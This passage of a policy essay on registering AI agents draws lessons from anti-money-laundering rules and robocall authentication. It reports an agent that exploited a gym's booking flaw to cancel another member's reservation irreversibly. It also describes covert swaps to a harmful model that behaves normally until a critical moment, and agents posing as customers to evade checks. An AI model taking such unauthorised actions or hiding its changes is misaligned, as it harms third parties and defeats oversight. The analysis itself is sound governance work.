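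Sub-agents from other companies lengthen the chain. If the Lisbon agent hires a specialist hotel agent, the traveller's signature covers the first agent, and the first agent's signature covers the second. The hotel has to check both links. Cancelling the first permission also has to cancel the second, or the hotel agent will keep booking after the traveller has called off the trip. Flanagan reports that engineers are still debating how much a service needs to know about a sub-agent. Tracing probably requires at least an unbroken chain to one operator who accepts responsibility.

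### A different agent under the same name

Signatures also stay valid when an operator swaps the agent's model but keeps the key. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes how someone could exploit this by building up a good reputation and then secretly swapping in a harmful model.

They propose two kinds of fingerprint. The first is a short code computed from the model itself, which changes if anyone alters the model. The second is a record of how the agent normally performs, which a service can compare with the agent's current behaviour.

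The first fingerprint is unreliable if the operator reports it, because a dishonest operator can keep sending the old fingerprint. Special hardware could verify which software is running, but Ramil and colleagues leave it out to keep their design widely compatible. The second fingerprint doesn't require trust in the operator, but it can raise false alarms because honest updates also change behaviour. It can also miss a swapped model that behaves normally until a critical moment.

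Whoever runs a register could ask operators to file a notice whenever they change the model or give the agent new powers, such as access to payments. Smaller changes should probably be exempt, because some operators adjust their agents' instructions every day and nobody would read a notice for each adjustment.

### One device for each identity

Software keys cost nothing to make, so one person can pose as thousands of operators or agents. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes to make this expensive by tying each identity to a physical device. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which has not endorsed it. Drake runs 1id.com, a company that registers agents under the scheme.

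The device is a security chip inside a computer or a separate security token. Its manufacturer has given it a certificate that identifies it. A company called a registrar checks the certificate and sends the device a challenge that only that device can answer. The registry then looks up the device in a worldwide index. If the device is already linked to an identity, the registry refuses to create another.

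Each false identity therefore needs its own device. If a device costs $50, ten thousand fake reviewers cost $500,000 instead of almost nothing. A device can never support a second identity, even after its owner retires the first, so replacing a banned identity means buying another device. But a fraudster who expects to take $20,000 from one victim won't mind paying $50. The method is much better suited to stopping crowds of fake identities than to stopping individual criminals.

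This protection applies only to the top two of Drake's five levels of assurance. The lower levels accept keys held in cloud services or ordinary software, where the holder or the cloud company can often create more keys. This limit matters because many agents run on rented servers. A provider with 50,000 agents in a data centre would have to share a few identities among them, buy tokens in bulk or accept a lower level.

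Even at the top level, a device proves very little about a person. It shows that the chip responding now is the one originally enrolled, but its owner may have lent it, sold it or left it in a computer that somebody else now controls. Drake's design also keeps the operator's contact details out of the central record. A registrar may collect them, though human operators are "accommodated but not required". An investigator could therefore establish that the same agent defrauded 40 people and still have no way to contact its operator.

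Registrars are another weak point. They compete for agents and must provide basic enrolment free, so careful checking costs them money and may send customers elsewhere. Drake acknowledges that a dishonest registrar could invent devices, and that the central index would catch duplicate devices but not invented ones. He proposes accrediting and auditing registrars, and removing the authority of bad ones. The same measures worked for corporate service providers in Jersey and the Cayman Islands, but they work only if someone applies them.

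### How an auditor would notice

A failed entry usually looks exactly like a good one. The table lists the main failures and what might give each of them away.

| Failure | Why the entry looks valid | Sign for an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Front person | A real person passed the identity check | The person can't explain what the agent does, or fronts many unrelated operators |
| Stolen credentials | The signatures are correct | Services report activity that is missing from the operator's own logs |
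| Stale record | The details were true when the operator filed them | Messages go unanswered, or the company no longer exists |
| Changed agent | The name and key are the same | The agent gives different results on the tests it took at registration, and nobody filed an update |
| Careless or dishonest registrar | The registrar vouches for it | Entries from one registrar fail spot checks far more often than the rest |

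Each sign has innocent explanations. An accountant may legitimately be the contact for 200 small firms, and a sole trader may be on holiday. Auditors should investigate these signs rather than cancel entries automatically, which would mostly hurt small operators.

The most revealing check is for the auditor to pick a registered agent, contact the person named in its entry and ask them to pause it for a minute. If the agent stops, the record is current, and the person either controls the agent or can quickly reach someone who does. A front person who can quickly phone the real operator would also pass, so the check is a better test of whether the register can be used to stop an agent than of whether it identifies who would pay for the damage.

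## Deciding who refuses an unregistered agent

A register changes behaviour only if a gatekeeper checks for registration and refuses agents without it. Otherwise, a scammer who never registers loses nothing, even if every entry in the register leads to a real person who answers the phone. The gatekeeper's refusals largely determine C, the coverage, in the formula for harm avoided.

### Registered but hardly supervised

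American rules against money laundering at first focused on banks. As Judge and Kashyap describe, it soon became clear that scrutinising bank payments more closely could push laundered money out of the banking system. In 1994 Congress required every money services business to register with FinCEN and made it a crime to run an unauthorised one.

Registration did not bring money services businesses up to the standard of banks. The regulator that examines a bank's finances also examines its anti-money-laundering work. For money services businesses, FinCEN gave that job to the Internal Revenue Service, the tax agency. The agency's supervision outside tax matters is reportedly far from effective, and enforcement is slow and limited. Banks invest more in compliance and seem to comply better. But banks can also lose their licences, so better supervision is probably not the whole explanation.

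Cryptocurrency firms were even less likely to be punished. In 2013 FinCEN made clear that the existing rules covered them, but Judge and Kashyap write that compliance seems to have stayed quite low for years, probably because enforcement was so rare. The Treasury cracked down only after it became obvious that criminals and sanctioned people were using "mixers", services that pool many people's coins to hide who owns which.

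Judge and Kashyap give no compliance rates for either group, so we can't tell from these cases how much enforcement is enough. There are better numbers for the American telephone network, which also resembles a register of agents more closely.

### How a phone company vouches for a call

Americans received about 4.2 billion robocalls in April 2026, or 13 per person, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026). Robocalls are automated calls with a recorded or artificial voice. Many are legal, such as a school's announcement of a snow closure. Scammers often fake the number shown on the screen so the call seems to come from a bank or a neighbour.

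Phone companies, or carriers, now have to sign calls under a standard called STIR/SHAKEN. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals from the Federal Communications Commission, the US telephone regulator, explains the process:

1. The carrier where the call starts attaches a digitally signed message containing its own name, the caller's number and a grade.
2. The grade states how much the carrier knows. An A means that it knows the customer and the customer's right to use the number. A B means that it knows only the customer, and a C that it can vouch for neither.
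3. The message travels with the call through any carriers in between.
4. The carrier that delivers the call checks the signature and can use the result to decide whether to block the call or label it as spam.

A signature alone doesn't stop a call. Refusal depends on a separate register, the Robocall Mitigation Database, in which each carrier certifies that it signs calls and files a plan for preventing illegal ones. Carriers may accept calls only from other carriers in the database, so a carrier that the FCC removes is "effectively disconnected from the U.S. phone network", according to the law firm alert *FCC Enforcement Action Removes Over 1,200 Providers from Robocall Mitigation Database* (2025).

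The database listed 10,872 carriers in April 2026, while the United States has about 471 million phone connections. Registering carriers instead of callers keeps the list short enough to check. A register of agent providers and operators would likewise be shorter and easier to check than a register of running copies.

### What five years of signing achieved

Carriers have been introducing the technology for roughly five years, according to *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* (Trusty, 2026), but nearly half of all calls still arrive unsigned. TransNexus, which sells robocall prevention software to carriers, reports in *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) that 54.8% of the calls its customers received were signed, the highest share it has seen. The shares for the three grades add up to only 47.5%, and TransNexus doesn't explain the difference. But the same sum was 41.0% in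 *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025* (2025), so signing is becoming more common.

Among seven of the largest carriers, 84% of calls were signed and verified in the first half of 2025, according to TNS (2025), another company that sells robocall protection. But signing works only on internet-based networks, and many smaller carriers still use older equipment. A call can lose its signature when it crosses an older part of the network. TransNexus suspects that some carriers deliberately route calls this way to hide that the calls came from them.

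The grades carry some information, since in August 2026 robocalls made up 1.6% of A-grade calls, 3.8% of B-grade calls and 7.8% of C-grade calls. But so many calls get an A that, on these figures, about 39% of signed robocalls had one. The ten carriers with the highest share of robocalls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed. Each carrier grades its own customers, who pay it to put their calls through.

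The FCC has used its power to disconnect carriers. It removed more than 1,200 from the database in August 2025 and another 14 in September 2026, according to *FCC Crackdown on Illegal Robocallers* (Sandberg, 2026). It is much less clear how many of them carried illegal calls. An FCC order in December 2024 covered more than 2,000 deficient registrations. STI-GA (2026), the industry body that governs the signing scheme, then searched for those companies among the ones authorised to sign. It found only 52 potential matches, and just seven had lost their authorisation by the end of 2025. Some companies had a second registration under the name of an owner or affiliate, and others fixed their paperwork and registered again. The FCC now requires removed carriers to get its express approval before refiling.

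In the same year, the scheme's administrator revoked the authorisation of 99 companies for unpaid fees and of 99 for not supplying the data used to set the fee. Unpaid fees are much easier to prove than complicity in fraud. A government running an agent register will face the same temptation to enforce what is easy to prove, and it could report an impressive number of cancelled entries even if few of them had anything to do with harm.

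The FCC admitted in May 2026 that "many bad actor providers remain". These providers don't seem especially hard to find. The FCC cites an analysis by ZipDX, a telecoms company, in which 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls examined. According to a consumer group it also cites, investigators repeatedly traced scam calls to a carrier called SK Teleco and told the carriers next in line, which kept accepting its calls. Carriers lose revenue when they refuse calls.

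The FCC therefore wants to make refusal harder for carriers to avoid. Under its proposals, a carrier would have to get a real business address and the owners' identity documents from every carrier that sends it calls, monitor the traffic and act on warning signs. It would also have to refuse unsigned calls on internet-based networks. A bill in Congress would instead make carriers post a bond before doing business, so that they and their insurers had money at risk.

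### Fewer complaints, more money lost

Complaints about robocalls have fallen since 2021, but not steadily. The table uses figures from the US Federal Trade Commission's *The National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025). Each year in the table ends on September 30.

| Fiscal year | Robocall complaints |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 3.43 million |
| 2022 | 1.84 million |
| 2023 | 1.16 million |
| 2024 | 1.10 million |
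| 2025 | 1.60 million |

Complaints fell by 68% in three years and then rose by 46% in one year. Nobody verifies them, and some people may have stopped bothering to complain.

Complaints fell while carriers were introducing signing, but other changes could explain the drop. Complaints peaked in 2017, years before signing began, and the FTC credits its lawsuits against internet phone companies and the makers of dialling software, according to Orrick (2026). All the major carriers now also offer call blocking and filtering, which can stop calls with or without a signature. Complaints rose in 2025 while more than 550 new companies were joining the signing scheme. The 1,200 carriers were removed only five weeks before that fiscal year ended, so we can't tell from these figures whether removing them worked.

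The scheme does make calls easier to trace, because a signature identifies the carrier that put the call on the network. But tracing has led to little punishment. The Congressional Research Service reports that the FCC referred nine robocall cases to the Justice Department for collection of fines between 2018 and late 2023, and that the department pursued two. Many of the callers are abroad.

Scammers also use channels that the scheme doesn't cover. Neither the database nor call signing applies to text messages, which were the most common way for impostor scams to reach people in 2025. People reported losing $3.5 billion to impostors that year, nearly three times as much as in 2020. Across all types of fraud, they reported losing $1.1 billion to scams that began with a phone call and $2.1 billion to scams that began on social media, according to Security Boulevard's *U.S. Consumers Lost $2.1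 Billion in Social Media Scams in 2025* (2026). The social media figure was eight times higher than in 2020. Scammers would probably have followed their victims onto social media even without the phone rules, so the increase may not be displacement, although it looks like it.

Even on the phone network, the FCC keeps having to close gaps. In December 2025 it tightened its rules for internet phone companies that get numbers directly, because robocallers had been using the growing number of these companies to get around signing and tracing (FCC, 2025). *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that eleven months later the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to American numbers.

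### Who could refuse an agent

A phone call has to go through a carrier, but no single network handles everything agents do. So a government that wants unregistered agents refused has to choose among several gatekeepers, each of which sees only part of what an agent does.

| Gatekeeper | What it can see | What it can refuse | How an agent gets around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Instructions and replies, across many customers | Further use of the model | It runs on a downloaded model |
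| Cloud host | Who pays for the server and how busy it is | The server | It moves to another host or a laptop |
| Large platform | The account and its activity on that platform | Logins, posts and purchases | It works in the user's own browser |
| Payment network | The card, the seller and the amount | The payment | It pays at the ordinary checkout, or does harm that needs no payment |
| Public service | The applicant and the application | The submission, within limits | It fills in the form as the applicant |

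A model provider can best see what an agent is trying to do, and it can stop thousands of copies at once. A payment network has almost no information about the agent's purpose, but it can act just before money moves. A public service has the least freedom to refuse, since people don't lose their right to a benefit because unregistered software filled in the form. Telephone rules similarly make an exception for emergencies, almost never allowing carriers to block a call to 911.

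How a gatekeeper earns money matters as much as what it can see. Model providers and cloud hosts generally charge by use, so, like carriers, they lose money when they refuse a customer and will tend to refuse too few agents. An airline loses little by turning an agent away, so it may refuse too many. Card networks and banks have more balanced incentives, because they earn something on each payment but often have to refund fraudulent ones.

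If each service does its own checking, a determined operator can keep trying. Suppose every website detects and refuses 90% of unregistered agents. An agent that tries 20 websites has a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, of getting into at least one. This assumes that the websites' mistakes are independent. If they all use the same detection software, an agent that fails at one will probably fail at most of the others. A payment network can apply one check on behalf of every shop that takes its cards, so it is probably the best place to start for agents that spend money.

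### Agents that sign and agents that look like the customer

Some agents can already identify themselves. Loosemore writes that agents running in cloud browsers, on the provider's computers instead of the user's, can sign their requests to a website. The website can then check the operator's signature, much as the last carrier checks a call.

Early payment schemes add limits to the signature. Loosemore describes how a signed instruction from the user, a tightly restricted means of payment and a proper record might fit together. For the trip to Lisbon, the bank could issue a card number that works once, at an airline, for up to €300, and decline any other payment. The bank already knows the traveller, so nobody would have to look up the agent in a register.

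Other agents work inside the user's own browser or phone apps, so the airline receives the same login, cookies and device information as it would from the traveller. Software that detects unnaturally fast or regular clicking will catch some of these agents, but it can't reliably show whether the traveller authorised them. The airline also can't refuse an agent that it mistakes for a customer.

This makes strict checks at a separate entrance risky. Loosemore's diagram of a well-run service includes the rule "No signature, no entry", which works if agents have to declare themselves. But if the ordinary website remains open, an operator can avoid the fees and checks for declared agents by sending its agent in as a customer. Some carriers may be using old networks in a similar way, to remove their signatures. The US bill's separate entrance for registered agents would have the same weakness.

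An honest operator will weigh the cost of registering against the income it would lose by not registering. In an invented example, an operator earns €2 on each of 50,000 bookings a year, or €100,000, and registration with an annual audit costs €10,000. If websites block 5% of its bookings because it is unregistered, it loses €5,000 and won't register. Once they block more than 10%, registering is cheaper. Websites could also encourage registration without detecting unregistered agents, for example by giving registered agents higher spending limits or exempting them from CAPTCHAs. The example doesn't apply to criminals, for whom registration also brings a risk of arrest.

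A government could also make browser companies mark the clicks that come from an agent. This would cover people who use an unmodified browser, but anyone with some skill could change an open-source browser to leave out the mark. The mark would also reveal to every website when somebody uses an agent, including a disabled person who can't manage without one.

### Models that anyone can download

Someone who runs an openly downloadable model at home needs no account with a model provider or cloud host, so the company best placed to observe the agent is absent. A law could require this person to register, but only the services the agent uses could enforce that, and to them the agent may look like an ordinary customer.

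What such an agent can do still depends on what those services allow. Holistic AI (2026), a company that sells tools for managing AI risks, describes an Australian man who used an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, to book a gym class. He was fourth on the waiting list and asked whether the agent could move him up. The agent found that the booking system let anyone cancel other members' reservations. It tested this by removing the person at the top of the list, and then could not restore that person's place.

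A registered agent could have done the same. Registration would have helped the gym find out who was responsible, but it may well have known that already from the booking. The gym needed a rule that only the person who made a reservation can cancel it. That rule would have stopped the agent and any human member who found the same flaw.

### Limits on the action itself

Loosemore would handle undeclared agents by putting limits on the action. A service should treat a valid login as evidence that someone controls the account, not that a human is clicking. For any important action, it should apply the same safeguards to everyone: a spending cap, a fresh confirmation, a receipt and a way to undo the action.

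If the traveller to Lisbon had set no cap, the airline could still ask for confirmation before selling a non-refundable ticket. A receipt would show the traveller what the agent had bought, and the right to cancel within a day would let the traveller correct a mistake cheaply.

British authorities give similar advice. In a paper, a group of UK regulators calls for clear thresholds at which an agent must defer to a person and warns against giving agents more access than they need, according to Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026). The National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to limit what agents can reach, monitor them and keep the ability to shut them down, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026).

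These limits fail in some cases. A fresh confirmation is useless if it arrives by email and the agent can read the user's email. The request has to go somewhere the agent can't reach, such as the bank's app on a phone the agent doesn't control. A leaked medical record or an insulting message to an employer can't be undone. Many fraud victims would confirm the payment themselves. The FTC describes scams that begin with a fake security alert and persuade people to move their savings to "protect" them. A cap or a day's delay might save some of the money, but asking the victim to confirm the payment probably won't.

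Limits on single actions also do little about volume. Loosemore reports that objections to property-tax valuations in one Dutch municipality rose by 400% after a company launched an AI service for filing them. People were using that service, but independent agents could make such surges more common. Each objection may be legal and within any reasonable limit for one household, while together they overwhelm the office. Registration wouldn't solve this either, though the municipality would know whom to ask for better-prepared objections.

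### What registration adds once the limits exist

Limits leave less harm for a register to prevent. Suppose faulty and criminal agents cost an airline an average of €1 per booking, and a register would prevent 30% of whatever harm the airline faced. Without limits, the register would save 30 cents per booking. If caps, confirmations and refunds have already prevented 80% of the harm, only 20 cents remain and the register would save 6 cents. A register that costs 10 cents per booking would therefore be worth paying for only without the limits. To break even with them, it would have to prevent half of the remaining harm.

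Registration might help if much of the remaining harm is spread across many accounts. A €100 cap per account still lets a scammer with 1,000 accounts take €100,000, and each bank sees only its own part. A faulty update could make a provider's agents buy the wrong ticket for 20,000 travellers, all within their caps. Someone who can connect these cases and reach the operator can stop them together, which is much harder if each airline only has a list of customers who want refunds.

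Registration could also make the limits less annoying. A service might let any agent, declared or not, spend up to €100 without further checks, and allow €2,000 for agents whose operator has registered and agreed to cover losses. Operators would register to get the higher limit, and the service would need to check the register only for larger purchases. A criminal could still send unregistered agents, but each account would be limited to €100, and the service could watch for many accounts that pay with the same card or deliver to the same address.

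## Deciding what happens once an agent is identified

When an agent buys 400 airline seats by mistake, the airline may know which agent did it, and the register may show who runs it. Someone still has to read a warning about the agent, stop it and make somebody repay the money lost. Banks have been sending governments warnings about their customers for decades, and their experience shows how easily such warnings go unread.

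### Nearly five million reports a year

American financial institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). That is about nine a minute, day and night. (Judge and Kashyap's figure for 2022, 3.6 million, is lower, probably because it covers fewer types of filer or a different period.)

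Nobody knows how many of these reports are useful. In 2022 GAO found that law enforcement agencies mostly don't record whether they are. Congress had ordered the Justice Department to produce yearly statistics on how often the reports contributed to arrests and convictions, but none of the agencies the department asked supplied them. FinCEN therefore can't tell banks which reports were useful.

According to the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, 19 large banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At the banks that tracked follow-ups, investigators followed up on a median of 4% of the reports. That figure leaves out investigators who read a report and had no questions, and it comes from an institute whose members would like to file fewer reports.

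The best official audit covers the reports banks file for cash transactions above $10,000, not suspicious activity reports. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that investigators had used FinCEN's portal to open 5.4% of the cash reports from a ten-year period. Most of these describe lawful business, so investigators probably open a larger share of suspicious activity reports. The share opened is also a poor measure of use, because investigators can download 5,000 reports at a time and read none, or get what they need from the search results without opening any.

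FinCEN's own survey had much more favorable results, with 91% of users calling the data valuable for detecting and deterring crime. FinCEN concedes that the low response rate may limit the survey's usefulness, and GAO had already found such surveys unreliable. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that people who benefit from a subsidy will always call it beneficial.

In 2025, 88.6% of the cases that the US tax agency's criminal investigators opened had a bank filing on the main suspect, but only 11.7% began with one. The investigators seem to use the filings mainly to look up people they already suspect.

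Reports can also help recover stolen money when they quickly reach someone with the power to freeze it. Through its Rapid Response Program, FinCEN alerts its counterparts abroad to stolen transfers and asks them to freeze the money. In 2025 the program handled 392 referrals covering $362.6 million in reported thefts. Foreign partners froze half of that, and victims got back $95.5 million. The referrals were few and averaged more than $900,000, so the program mostly helps victims of large thefts.

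### Why banks report too much

The economist Előd Takáts explained the flood of reports with a formal model. In the version by Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, it works like this:

1. A bank pays to monitor a transaction and gets an unreliable signal of whether it is money laundering.
2. The bank reports the transaction or stays silent. A short report can't convey everything the bank knows, so the government sees only whether there is one.
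3. The government decides how hard to investigate, depending on whether it received a report.
4. If the government proves laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. It never fines a bank for reporting an innocent customer.

A bank that has monitored a transaction will therefore report it whenever

chance of laundering × chance that the government uncovers it × fine > cost of reporting

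In an example with invented numbers, a report costs a bank $100, and the government uncovers 10% of unreported laundering. A suspicious-looking transaction has a 5% chance of being laundering, and an ordinary one has a 0.05% chance. If the fine for unreported laundering is above $20,000, the bank saves money on average by reporting suspicious transactions. Above $2 million, it also saves money by reporting ordinary ones. Investigators then get a report on every transaction, so the reports don't help them decide where to look.

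In the model, very high fines produce no more prosecutions than no fines, and everyone also has to pay for the paperwork. Cheaper reporting makes the problem worse. If software cuts the cost of a report to $5, a fine of $100,000 is enough to make the bank report everything.

Takáts also concludes that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will investigate more. Unreported laundering is then more likely to come to light, so a smaller fine gives the bank the same incentive. His other remedies are a period without fines for banks that report well and a fee for each report. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole, because they are meant to make each bank think before it files.

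American data fit the model. Fines rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001, and banks filed more reports every year, but laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then fell. A few years of data from one country can't rule out other causes, such as a change in prosecutors' priorities after the attacks of September 2001. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that Italian banks filed more reports after inspections, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is compatible with the American data if Italian banks had been reporting too little, since the model predicts that moderate pressure improves reporting.

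Recent American proposals follow part of Takáts's advice. Under FinCEN's April 2026 plan, once a bank has properly set up its programme, regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious failures in running it. FinCEN accepts that no bank can detect and report everything, as BakerHostetler notes. The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly (2026 Q3)* (2026). With less to fear from regulators, banks might file fewer purely defensive reports. But K2 Integrity, a consultancy, points out that the FinCEN proposal doesn't revise the reporting requirements or make law enforcement more open about how it uses the reports.

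### Finding 100 cases among 100,000 transactions

Suppose 100 of 100,000 transactions are laundering, and investigators have time to read 1,000 reports. A strict filing rule produces 1,000 reports, which cover 60 of the 100 cases. A loose rule produces 20,000 reports, which cover 95. The investigators can't tell which of the 20,000 reports are better, so they pick 1,000 at random.

| | Strict rule | Loose rule |
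|---|---|---|
| Reports filed | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| True cases among them | 60 | 95 |
| Share of reports read | 100% | 5% |
| True cases that investigators read about | 60 | About 5 |

The loose rule flags more true cases, but investigators would miss nearly all of them among the other reports. To find as many as they would under the strict rule, they would need software that ranked 60 of the 95 true cases among the first 1,000 reports.

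The result changes if the police already have a suspect and only want to search for a name. They can then find 95 cases under the loose rule instead of 60, which helps explain why investigators tend to defend mass reporting. An archive like this could help trace an agent weeks after a fraud, but to stop an agent, somebody has to notice the right report while it is still running.

### The $18.3 trillion that TD Bank did not monitor

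Too little monitoring is as bad as too much reporting. The TD Bank case shows that a bank can have an adequate programme on paper without knowing what happens to much of its customers' money.

In Takáts's model, a bank stops monitoring when fines cost less than the monitoring would. FinCEN's penalties in fiscal year 2025, against TD Bank and two other firms, totaled a little over $1.3 billion. That is about $70 for every $1 million in transactions that TD Bank failed to monitor, though the Justice Department also prosecuted the bank.

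A provider of AI agents could have the same gap. For example, it might register every agent and publish a monitoring policy, while its software did not monitor anything the agents did through outside tools. An inspector should therefore ask what share of the agents' actions is monitored and check the answer against the logs.

### Which events should trigger a report about an agent

An agent's software can write and send a report for almost nothing, so the cost of reporting in Takáts's formula is close to zero. Even a small fine for failing to report would then make a provider report every failed login. A reporting rule for agents should instead cover a few serious events and require that each report go to someone who can act on it. The deadlines below are suggestions.

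| Event | Who should get the report | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| An agent keeps acting after an order to stop | Emergency contacts at the provider and the services it is using | Minutes |
| The same fault hits many users | The provider and the payment networks | An hour |
| An agent gets into a system without permission | The system's owner, then the authority | Hours after discovery |
| An agent tries to break in and fails | The system's owner | A day |
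| A user disputes one purchase | The operator | As for any complaint |

Providers should notify the victim before the authority because the victim can change passwords and fix the vulnerability. Services Australia could not do this while OpenAI took at least 29 days to report the Medicare breach. Providers should also have to stop the agent even if they have reported it. BuzzFeed News reported that banks that flag a suspicious payment may still process it and earn money on it.

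An authority should work out how many reports its staff can read before it decides what to ask for. Ten people who each spend half an hour on a report can read about 160 a day, or 40,000 in a working year. Information about ordinary errors can go into periodic summaries. AI Frontiers, reporting on an August 2026 workshop, proposes "model deployment cards" that would describe how agents behave once people are using them.

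Takáts's reporting fee would work less well for AI agents, because it would discourage a volunteer moderator from reporting a dangerous agent. The authority could instead read reports from reliable sources first and give lower priority to providers whose reports are mostly false alarms.

### Why minutes matter

A fast agent can do a lot of damage before services learn that it has lost its registration. For example, a hijacked shopping agent that works for thousands of users and buys a €50 gift card every two seconds spends €1,500 a minute. The losses after the register revokes its registration depend on how services find out.

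| How services check | Average delay | Loss after cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| They download a list of cancelled agents once a day | 12 hours | €1,080,000 |
| They download the list once an hour | 30 minutes | €45,000 |
| They accept only credentials that expire after five minutes | 2.5 minutes | €3,750 |
| They ask the register before every purchase | Almost none | Almost nothing |

If services check the register each time they deal with an agent, an outage forces them to either refuse every agent or risk accepting cancelled ones. The register's operator can also see where each agent shops. A reasonable compromise is to use short-lived credentials for small purchases and a live check for large ones. Private companies are already building something similar. According to theCUBE Research's *The Agent Economy Is Building Itself a Credit Bureau*, the credit bureau Experian now issues a "trust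 token" for each transaction and continuously scores agents on their behaviour.

Checking an agent quickly does little good if the decision to stop it takes hours. If an official takes eight hours to approve the cancellation, the gift-card agent spends another €720,000. Several parties therefore need the power to act alone, each within limits. The user can withdraw the agent's permission, the operator can stop its own agents, the provider can halt every copy of a faulty version, and a shop can refuse an agent at its own checkout. Whoever runs the register (the Federal Trade Commission, under the US bill) could let a duty officer suspend an agent everywhere for 24 hours and require a second official to approve anything longer.

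Police may sometimes ask to leave a scam agent running while they trace its owner. FinCEN similarly found that many large banks watch a customer closely after a second suspicious activity report and may then close the account, depending on whether law enforcement is interested. Any delay in shutting down an agent should last hours, not weeks, because people keep losing money while it runs.

Revocation also doesn't stop an agent from running on somebody's laptop or trying services that don't check whether it has been revoked. Stopping the software requires control over the machine. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the chipmaker NVIDIA that runs each agent in a closed environment and can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent that tries to leave.

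### When the register suspends the wrong agent

Automatic suspension will mostly affect innocent operators, even if the alarm is very accurate. If 100 of a million agents are dangerous on a given day, an alarm that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will suspend 90 dangerous agents and about 1,000 harmless ones. A wrongful suspension is tolerable if it lasts an hour, but a month-long one could ruin a small travel firm.

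A suspension should expire unless someone renews it, and it should cover as little as possible. If only one version of an agent is faulty, the register can suspend that version without affecting the operator's other agents. The operator should be told at once, with enough detail to find the fault, and be able to reach someone who can lift the suspension the same day. Permanent removal needs a proper hearing, with an appeal to somebody outside the register. Services also have to learn about a reinstatement as quickly as they learned about the removal, or the operator will lose customers even after a successful appeal.

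Banks need less secrecy than they have tended to assume. In September 2026, American regulators confirmed that a bank may tell a customer it closed an account over suspected fraud and discuss the transactions involved, though it still can't reveal that it filed a report. A register could likewise disclose what an agent did without naming whoever complained.

### Who pays for the damage

Courts have long dealt with non-human owners. In a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan shows that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have held legal status through human officeholders whom "the law can locate, question, prosecute, and replace", but an AI agent may have no such person behind it.

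Lawyers disagree about whether the user or the developer should pay when an agent does harm, and whether the victim must prove carelessness (negligence) or only that the agent caused the harm (strict liability). CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) points out that every answer assumes the victim can identify the defendant. This is the strongest argument for registration, because it applies even when nobody could have stopped the agent in time.

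In a negligence case, a company may argue that nobody could have predicted what its agent did. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that accepting this defence merely because the chain of events was novel or obscure would misplace responsibility. Blycha and colleagues add that the law generally requires the kind of harm to be foreseeable, not its exact course, and that published incidents have put companies on notice.

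For the Lisbon agent, a sensible rule would make the operator refund the traveller first, then let the operator recover the money from the provider if the fault was in the product. The traveller wouldn't have to work out whether the travel firm's instructions or the provider's model caused the mistake. If the traveller is also the operator, the claim would go straight to the provider.

An agent can sometimes be identified without a register. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over alleged cyberattacks by its agents, including the one on Hugging Face. The state knew whom to sue because OpenAI had come forward. It alleges that OpenAI developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

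### Insurance and bonds

A right to compensation is worthless if the operator has no money. Compulsory insurance would help, and would give insurers a reason to check for spending caps and charge careless operators more. If 1% of operators each cause €20,000 of damage a year, the expected annual loss per operator is €200, and an insurer could charge each one €250 a year.

That price assumes the accidents are independent. If all 10,000 operators use the same model and a faulty update causes €20,000 of damage at each, the insurer owes €200 million but collects only €2.5 million a year in premiums. Insurers would probably cap their payouts or exclude such events, so victims would have the least protection in the largest accidents. Insurers also usually don't cover crimes the customer commits on purpose.

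A surety bond is a guarantee from a third company, the surety. If the operator doesn't pay a valid claim, the surety pays it, up to a limit, and then tries to recover the money from the operator. The surety therefore has a reason to investigate operators before it guarantees them. But the bond may not cover all the losses. If an agent costs 200 travellers €900 each, a €50,000 bond pays each of them €250.

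Some writers want agents with no owner to put up the money themselves. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, asks whether the prospect of losing assets would make such agents behave better, and notes that they can't legally hold any today. Broughel replies that the approach assumes agents want something that the legitimate economy supplies. He accepts that some bad actors will evade the rules while the compliant bear the costs, and would judge the rules by whether they improve behaviour at the margin. That test is fair for a bond too, provided it includes the costs to honest operators.

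### Werbach's three tiers

Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, combines identification, liability and money in one proposal. Registration would have three levels:

- **Basic** registration gives an agent a unique identifier, so that the legal system can see it.
- **Standard** registration gives the agent a defined legal form and brings legal protections, to encourage people to register voluntarily.
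- **Full** registration requires a surety bond, posted through a program on a blockchain, and a contract for settling disputes that both people and software can read.

The main attraction of registering is limited liability, which caps what an operator can lose, as it does for a company's shareholders. If an operator abuses the protection, a court could set it aside, which lawyers call piercing the veil. Werbach expects registration to produce the data that insurers need, and he expects cheaper insurance to lead more operators to register, without any government mandate.

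The proposal gives honest operators a reason to sign up, and those whose agents pose the greatest risk face the strictest requirements. A hobbyist with a search agent could stay at the basic level, while a company whose agents move customers' savings would post a bond, so that some money is available before anything goes wrong.

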